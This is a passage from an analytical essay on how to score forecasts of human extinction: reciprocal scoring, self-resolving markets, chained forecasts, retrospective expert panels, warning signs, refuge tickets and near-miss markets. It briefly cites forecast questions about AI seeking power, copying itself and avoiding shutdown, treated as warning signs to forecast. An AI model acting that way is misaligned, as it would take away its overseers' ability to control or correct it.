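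Private information causes a similar problem. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, showed that paying people to agree doesn't ensure truthful answers. It draws out common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows that everyone knows. Suppose forecasters start at 10%, and one of them reads an obscure article that raises her estimate to 30%. She thinks there is an even chance that the other team has read it. If readers answer 30% and non-readers 10%, she should expect 20% on average and answer that. But readers on the other team will also answer 20%, which lowers her expectation to 15%. If she keeps reasoning this way, she ends up back at 10%, and the article has no effect on her report.

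As a remedy, *Reciprocal Scoring* proposes large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Sharing within a large team helps a great deal if forecasters also care slightly about the truth. If the truth gets a twentieth of the weight, a forecaster who has read the article answers 28% when she is 99.5% sure the other team has it, but only 12% when she is 50% sure.

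Friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number and skip the research. To discourage this, organisers can keep team membership anonymous, monitor the discussions and score people against several teams. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, these measures probably wouldn't stop a dedicated cheater, but people could in theory cheat in any tournament.

### A test on questions with answers

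In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions whose answers they could look up within weeks. They asked online survey workers about conditions on 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in India and New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each question, participants gave a best estimate and four other numbers to show how uncertain they were, such as a number they thought the answer had a 5% chance of falling below. After excluding people who rushed, failed checks or gave illogical answers, the researchers had 1,284 participants.

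They randomly assigned these people to three groups. In the Brier group, $100 bonuses went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes. In the reciprocal group, the bonuses went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the bonuses went to five people chosen by lottery.

| Group | People | Error of best estimate | Error across all five numbers | Minutes spent |
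|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The figures are median errors, so lower is better. Zero is the control group's average error, and one unit is the standard deviation of that group's errors. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its average.

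On the main measure, the error of the best estimate, the reciprocal group did about as well as the Brier group and clearly better than the control group. On the secondary measure, which used all five numbers, it did slightly worse than the Brier group, and the difference was statistically significant. The group averages are less conclusive. The averages for best estimates were −0.12 for the reciprocal group and −0.18 for the Brier group, with a margin of error of about 0.13 on the difference. Reciprocal scoring may therefore have kept all the benefit of Brier scoring or lost most of it.

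But the participants were in a different position from Anna, Bob and Charlie. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for ordinary Brier scores, so they had a reason to be accurate, and the survey workers couldn't win by all agreeing on zero. The researchers also told the workers that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The experiment is good evidence that people forecast well when they try to match a panel that has its own reason to be accurate, but it doesn't test whether two teams would stay honest if they had only each other to match.

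It also doesn't test questions about very unlikely events, where a squared-error reward hardly penalises understating the risk. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend logarithmic scores for existential risks.

Scoring people against each other also wouldn't correct a mistake they all share. The median forecast for new COVID-19 cases in India was about 122,000 in the reciprocal group and 118,000 in the Brier group, but the panel that the reciprocal group was trying to match forecast about 75,000. If the researchers had scored the workers against each other, answers around 120,000 would have scored best, whatever the true number was.

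### Two teams that agreed

A second study in *Reciprocal Scoring* tested the method in conditions closer to its real use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 hypothetical policies, such as a federal mask mandate. Their bonuses depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's medians. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 (1 would mean identical rankings).

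Nobody could check those answers, but the forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of that September. Other forecasts at the time were also too low for 2020, so reciprocal scoring may not be the cause. But Karger and colleagues write that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth", and nobody could have told from the close agreement about policies that the forecasters were badly underestimating the epidemic.

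In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 people who replied said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. Some respondents had suspected the other team of bias. Others had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

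Teams can also agree because they find the same source. Astral Codex Ten points out that forecasters could match the best published research on COVID-19 policies by finding the leading paper and repeating its results. On an extinction question, both teams could look up the Metaculus forecast. If survivor-only scoring had pushed that forecast down, reciprocal scoring would reward both teams for repeating it.

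### Matching someone who knows more

Some of these problems arise because the people a forecaster has to match may know less than she does. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose scoring her against someone who knows more. Forecasters take turns, and each sees all the earlier forecasts before making her own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed probability of closing. When it closes, the organiser treats the final forecast as the answer and pays each forecaster for how much she improved on the previous forecast, except the last few, who get a flat fee.

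The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and has extra evidence of her own. If everyone is honest, an early forecaster's best guess at the final forecast is her own estimate. She might try to mislead later forecasters, but the evidence they add makes this unprofitable if enough of them forecast after her. To score about 20 people and pay the last five a flat fee, the organiser would close the market with a probability of 1 in 25 after each forecast. Each person would then have about an 18% chance of being among the last five.

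This design also discourages forecasters from all repeating the same number, because then nobody earns anything for improving the forecast. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that in many related methods, known as peer prediction, uninformative answers can score at least as well as honest ones. The Bayesian truth serum, which asks people to predict how others will answer, is another related method.

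The proof assumes that all the forecasters would agree if they had the same evidence. It also assumes that, once you know the truth, one forecaster's evidence doesn't help you predict another's. Neither assumption fits extinction well, because forecasters start from very different views and read many of the same papers. Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments on their method the most important next step.

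### Predicting what people will say in five years

People in five years should also know more than people today. Astral Codex Ten describes a way to use this for questions such as whether America will have a larger economy than China in 2100. In 2095, people would bet on the answer. In 2090, they would bet on the 2095 market's forecast, and so on back to the present. Everyone would get paid within five years, and each market would still give a forecast for 2100. A forecaster who already expects to have a higher estimate in five years should raise their estimate now.

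*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a global forecasting platform that would give long-range forecasts provisional scores, using methods such as peer prediction, and check them against facts where possible. But the only fact the platform could ever record about extinction is that it hasn't happened yet.

Scoring each extinction forecast against a later one rewards understating the risk, even if everyone in the future is honest. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, including a 2% chance in the next five years. Out of 100 possible futures, humanity goes extinct within five years in two, goes extinct later in eight, and survives in 90. People who are alive in five years should therefore put the remaining risk at 8 in 98, or 8.2%. The forecaster gets a score only if those people exist, so she scores best by reporting 8.2% instead of the 10%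 she believes.

That is much better than zero. Survivor-only scoring of a direct question leaves out the whole 10% risk, while with this question it leaves out only the risk in the first five years. But this works only if the people who answer in five years report what they believe.

### How the chain unravels

Suppose the organiser scores every forecast in the chain only if humanity survives, and every forecaster wants the best score and expects later forecasters to want the same. Forecasters in 2095 will be asked for the probability that humanity will be extinct by 2100. Their best report is zero, as on any other question scored only if humanity survives. Forecasters in 2090 can work this out, so they will predict that the 2095 forecast will be zero. Forecasters in 2085 will predict the same for the 2090 forecast, and the same reasoning, repeated back to the present, leads today's forecasters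 to report zero.

Someone who buys a "yes" ticket in a long-running market and plans to resell it faces the same problem. She needs a later buyer, who needs another, and whoever holds the ticket last can never collect.

To stop the unravelling, the chain needs an anchor, a group of forecasters who will report their true beliefs whatever the score. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest something similar for their market. If the organiser puts enough trusted people at the end, the people before them have a reason to be honest, and so do the people before those. In an extinction chain, how soon the anchor comes also matters. The table assumes a 10% risk spread evenly over 75 years.

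| When trusted forecasters answer | Best report today |
|---|---|
| In a week | 10.0% |
| In 1 year | 9.9% |
| In 5 years | 9.4% |
| In 25 years | 6.8% |
| In 50 years | 3.5% |
| In 70 years | 0.7% |
| Never | 0% |

If only the last group is honest, today's forecast will still be less than a tenth of the true risk. That group will report the risk in the final five years, and the earlier groups will pass its number back. Today's forecast therefore leaves out all the risk before those five years, even though nobody in the chain has lied about the question they were asked.

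Real forecasters may not follow the reasoning through 15 steps, and they may doubt that later groups will care only about their scores. That doubt gives them a reason to report more honestly. If each future group has an independent 20% chance of ignoring the chain and honestly reporting the remaining risk, today's best report is about 6.9%. If the chance is 50%, the best report is 8.7%.

An organiser could also use prepayment to account for the risk that a link leaves out, and settle the adjustment when the next group answers. But this brings back the problem of discounting. With an anchor one year away and a 2% discount rate, a forecaster's best report would be 11.8%, compared with 9.9% if the organiser left that risk out. When the risk within a link is smaller than the discount, prepayment adds a larger error than it removes.

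Putting the anchor a week away is simpler, and it turns the chain back into reciprocal scoring against a trusted panel. The organiser could pay the panel a flat fee so that its members gain nothing by lying, but this would also give them no financial reason to research carefully. Everyone else would have a reason to predict the panel's forecasts accurately, including any mistakes they expect it to make.

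## Can survivors, or events that leave survivors, supply the missing score?

An organiser could ask the trusted panel to answer after the deadline instead of next week. If humanity reaches 2100, the panel would estimate how large the risk of extinction had been, and the organiser would pay today's forecasters for matching that estimate. The panel's members could only have observed "no extinction", but they could still say that the risk had been 5% or 40%. If they were paid a flat fee, they would have no incentive to say zero.

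Today's forecasters wouldn't be paid until 2100, and then only if humanity survived. As with survivor-only scoring, the wait itself doesn't change their best report.

### Subtracting the evidence of survival

Two linked markets on Manifold use this idea. In 2100, a panel of experts will state a Beta distribution for the chance that humanity would survive from 2024 to 2100. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about an unknown chance with two numbers, alpha and beta. The best single estimate of that chance is alpha/(alpha + beta), so Beta(10, 2) means a 10/12 chance of survival, or a 16.7% risk of extinction. Beta(1,000, 200) gives the same estimate with much more confidence.

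Someone unsure how biased a coin is can add one to alpha for every head and one to beta for every tail. The experts in 2100 will have seen one "head", humanity's survival, that nobody had seen in 2024. Traders in Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign to* therefore predict the panel's median alpha minus one, while traders in Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to* predict its median beta. If the panel says Beta(10, 2), the markets will settle at 9 and 2, which implies a risk of 2/11, or 18.2%.

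The creator calls the markets a proof of concept. The beta market had three traders and stood at 2.2, while the alpha market had none and stood at 1. Together those prices imply a 69% risk of extinction, but with so few traders that figure isn't a meaningful estimate.

Taking the two medians separately can also produce strange results. Suppose three experts give Beta(2, 8), Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10). Two of them put the risk at 10%, but the median alpha is 9 and the median beta is 8. After subtracting one from alpha, the markets would settle at 8 and 8, which implies a risk of 50%. An organiser could avoid this by subtracting one from each expert's alpha, calculating each expert's risk estimate, and taking the median of those estimates, which here is 11%.

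### The panels that are missing

Subtracting one gives the right answer if survival is the only relevant thing the panel has learned since 2024. But experts in 2100 should know much more, such as how close the century's crises came to disaster and whether advanced AI was hard to control.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be safe, with no risk of extinction, or dangerous, with a 50% risk. A forecaster who can't tell which should believe that q is 25%. By 2100, any survivors will have found out which kind of world they live in.

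| | Safe world | Dangerous world |
|---|---|---|
| Histories, out of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Histories with survivors | 50 | 25 |
| Risk that the panel reports | 0% | 50% |

The panels' reports average 16.7% across the 75 histories that have a panel. If the organiser pays a forecaster to match the panel, using a squared-error score, she should therefore report 16.7% instead of the 25% she believes. The average is lower than 25% because half of the dangerous histories have no panel, even though every panel tells the truth about its own world.

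Subtracting one from alpha barely changes the estimate. A panel that knows its world had a 50% risk will be very confident, so it might report Beta(5,000, 5,000). Lowering alpha to 4,999 leaves the estimate at about 50%.

The size of the error depends on how unsure the forecaster is about the true risk. If the panels will discover that risk, her best report is

q − (variance of the true risk) / (1 − q)

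where the variance measures how widely her guesses about the true risk are spread around q. In all four rows below, she believes that q is 25%.

| What she thinks the true risk could be | Her best report |
|---|---|
| Certainly 25% | 25% |
| 15% or 35%, equally likely | 23.7% |
| 0% or 50%, equally likely | 16.7% |
| 0% (three chances in four) or 100% (one in four) | 0% |

The last row describes a forecaster who thinks advanced AI will prove either harmless or certain to kill everyone. She expects any panel that convenes to conclude that humanity was never in danger, so her best forecast is still zero, as it was under survivor-only scoring.

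In principle, an organiser could make up for the missing panels by giving more weight to panels that report a high risk. If a panel concludes that the risk was p, the organiser multiplies the forecasters' scores by 1 / (1 − p). Scores in the dangerous world then count double, so its 25 surviving histories carry as much weight as the full 50 would have, and the best report is 25% again. This works only for forecasters who trust the panels to find the true risk, so it doesn't overturn the proof that no survivor-only payment is strictly proper. It also can't correct for worlds where extinction was certain, since they leave no panels.

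### Asking what people should have believed

The organiser could instead ask the panel what it was reasonable to believe at the time. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* is due to be resolved by a poll of philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences in 2100. They will say what probability it was correct to assign, in 2023, to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. If "correct" means justified by the evidence available in 2023, panels in the safe and the dangerous world should both say 25%, and so should today's forecaster.

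But the panel would have to ignore everything it had learned since 2023, including the fact that its members were alive. One commenter predicted that "the hindsight bias will be enormous". Another replied that people have managed to estimate the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without much hindsight bias. Kennedy's estimate that the odds were between one in three and even shows that survivors don't always decide they were safe. But if hindsight lowered every panel's answer from 25% to 10%, forecasters would do best to report 10%, and no later event could show that the panel was wrong.

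The first commenter also pointed out that if advanced AI would kill everyone, the people who answer the poll must live in a world that never built it. They might then know little more about its dangers than we do.

The market stood at 38% with 17 traders, far above the 14% on Manifold's ordinary market about AI wiping out humanity before 2100, even though the poll covers a shorter period. We would expect such a gap if the ordinary market discouraged "yes" bets, but 17 traders are too few to show that it does, and the poll also counts fates worse than extinction.

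### Disasters that leave someone to count

Survivors can score a forecast of a disaster smaller than extinction whether or not the disaster happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Assuming that AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10% for a catastrophe related to AI and 15% for one from any cause.

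A disaster that kills everyone also kills more than 10%, so part of that 15% is impossible to score. Suppose it consists of a 12% chance of a catastrophe with survivors and a 3% chance of extinction. Humanity would survive in 97 of 100 futures, and 12 of those 97 would include a catastrophe, so the best report is 12.4%. If the chance of a catastrophe with survivors were 3% and the chance of extinction were 12%, the best report would be 3.4%.

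A forecast scored this way estimates the chance of a catastrophe, assuming that humanity survives. To turn it into a forecast of extinction, we would also need to know what share of catastrophes would kill everyone, but survivors can study only catastrophes that left some people alive.

Smaller disasters may also change the risk of larger ones. Some of the experts expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of people. If they are right, an AI accident that killed thousands might lower the risk of extinction, even though it showed that AI was dangerous.

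### Warning signs

An organiser can get a score even sooner by asking about early signs of danger, but signs that are both reasonably likely and informative are hard to find. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues compare two possible signs of a coming nuclear war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would be alarming, but they put its chance below one in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea might have a 1% to 10% chance, but would barely change anyone's estimate of the long-run risk.

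In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find better signs. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. A conditional tree joins such events into branches, each ending with a new estimate of the final risk.

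Eight superforecasters, who on average put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25%, then rated the most promising questions by estimating how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how much of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each answer could be expected to remove. A score of 100% would mean that the answer removed all of it.

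| Event | By | Average chance | Average change in extinction risk | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 23 times as high | 6.3% |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 16% | 13 times as high | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 times as high | 1.7% |
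| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 times as high | 1.6% |
| AI passes a long Turing test (from existing platforms) | 2030 | 43% | 1.1 times as high | 0.3% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a statistically significant difference. Among questions due later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

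The improvement is large, but about 94% of the uncertainty would remain even with the best question. The ratings also depend heavily on a few people. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table only a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That person's score for the question was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

People can also disagree about what a sign means. A separate group of experts, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 17% on average, gave their highest average rating to a different question: whether 2070 would arrive without any AI that was both highly capable and reliably aligned with human goals. If it did, these experts would raise their estimates of the risk by about half, but the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken the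 absence of such AI as a sign that nobody had built highly capable AI at all.

### The step from a sign to extinction

To get a forecast of extinction from a warning sign, a forecaster needs three numbers:

q = P(sign) × P(extinction given the sign) + P(no sign) × P(extinction given no sign)

Survivors can properly score only the first. In the example below, a concerned forecaster and a sceptic agree only about the sign.

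| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the sign by 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| Risk of extinction if it appears | 45% | 3% |
| Risk of extinction if it doesn't | 20% | 0.5% |
| Overall risk of extinction | 25% | 1% |

In 2030, both will get the same score as each other for the sign, whether or not it appears. The numbers in the second and third rows are forecasts of extinction. If an organiser scores them only when humanity survives, a forecaster gets the best score by reporting zero for each.

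McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again in 2030 to see whether they have changed their minds as much as they predicted. This would test how well people know their own reasoning, which they may not know well. Many participants at first gave answers implying that a sign followed by extinction was more likely than extinction itself. Two of the superforecasters also raised their estimates about fourfold between the main survey in 2023 and a follow-up in 2024, perhaps because of recent events or because the follow-up made them think through more scenarios. But even somebody who updates exactly as predicted could be wrong about how much to update.

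Better indicators may not settle the disagreement soon either. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the best questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer should narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to only about 21.5.

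The scores could also help decide whom to trust about extinction. If people who are good at forecasting the next few years also tended to agree about extinction, that would be some evidence for their view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* checked this using the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

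The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

A simple rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the typical participant, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Short-term scores can favour people who expect little to change, much as scoring forecasts only if humanity survives favours optimists. The next large group of answers, due in 2030, should be a better test because forecasters had to look further ahead.

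### Tickets to a shelter

Robin Hanson proposed selling people a chance to live through the disaster instead of promising them a payment afterward. *Refuge Markets* describes a shelter in a mine with years of food and power. It would house forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. The operators would keep it sealed against pandemics and open it every six months. Anyone could buy a ticket for one of the amateur places on a future date and resell it before then.

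People who think a disaster is likely should pay more for a refuge ticket, and they pay while the seller can still enjoy the money. The price also depends on interest rates, the local economy and how rich people are. To correct for this, Hanson proposes in *Compare Refuge, Resort* pairing each refuge with a nearby resort that is just as basic but offers little protection. The number of resort tickets it takes to buy one refuge ticket would then indicate the danger.

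Suppose a week at the resort costs $100. A buyer thinks a disaster has a 0.01% chance of starting that week and that the refuge would raise her chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points. She values certain survival at $1 million. The protection is then worth 0.0001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $50, to her, so she will pay up to $150 for a week at the refuge, 1.5 times the price of the resort.

Hanson also suggests tickets that are valid only if something else happens first, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this, and the chance of a disaster that week would then rise to 1%. With this condition, a resort ticket is worth $5 and a refuge ticket $255, or 51 times as much. The 5% lowers both prices by the same proportion, so the ratio shows how much more dangerous the world would be after the break. Policymakers could compare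 the ratios with and without a proposed policy, such as a climate engineering programme, to see which option traders thought was safer.

The ratio alone doesn't reveal the chance of a disaster, because the buyer would also pay $150 if the disaster were twice as likely and the refuge half as effective. Traders must also expect the refuge to honour their tickets. One commenter on Hanson's proposal predicted that if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations, "those in power" would confiscate the tickets. If traders saw a 50% chance of confiscation, the ratio would fall from 51 to 26 although the danger was the same. Hanson's reply to this kind of worry is that it would distort advice about a policy only if the policy itself affected whether refuges honour tickets, but war between nuclear powers could well have that effect.

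*Bets on an Extreme Future* adds that the tickets are useful only if shelters can help and people have time to reach one. A disaster that would kill everyone in the refuge adds nothing to the ticket's price, however likely it is. But if the people in the refuge survive and can rebuild, humanity isn't extinct. Ticket prices therefore reflect the fear of disasters that a refuge would help people survive. Prices for stronger and weaker refuges could show how severe traders expect those disasters to be, but not how likely they think even the strongest refuge is to fail.

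The refuge might save humanity even if its ticket prices proved a poor forecast. Hanson expected that ticket sales wouldn't cover its costs, so somebody would have to subsidise it, both for the forecast and for the chance of saving humanity.

### Betting on near misses

Stuart Armstrong doubts that refuge tickets would give accurate prices even if shelters worked and tickets were honoured, because the market would correct only people who overestimate the risk. He argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that someone who bets on an existential disaster makes money only if it happens. People who overestimate the risk therefore gradually lose money, but people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes, and perhaps not even then.

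A trader could also profit without a disaster by buying refuge tickets cheaply and selling them when other people become frightened. But she would be betting on other people's fears, and nothing would correct those fears if they were too low.

Armstrong suggests betting on near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving a nuclear power, or accidents in nuclear plants and biology laboratories. People survive these events, and they happen often enough to correct mistakes in both directions.

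Suppose there is a 20% chance of a near miss each year, and one near miss in 100 would kill everyone. A trader who underestimates the danger sells a ticket each year for 5 cents and has to pay the buyer $1 if a near miss happens that year. Over ten years she collects 50 cents and pays out about $2 on average, with an 89% chance of paying at least once. A trader who overestimates the danger and buys a ticket each year for 40 cents spends $4 and gets back about $2 on average. The chance of extinction in those ten years is only 2%, and a trader who sold tickets on extinction wouldn't have to pay even if it happened.

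The market would need a clear definition of a near miss. Astronomers can agree on whether a meteor passed inside the Moon's orbit, but people may argue for years about whether a war nearly became nuclear.

Even with a perfect definition, the price would reflect only how often traders expect near misses. Suppose two traders both expect a near miss in 20% of years, but the first thinks one near miss in 100 would kill everyone and the second thinks one in four would. They will pay the same for a ticket, although the first puts the yearly risk of extinction at 0.2% and the second at 5%.
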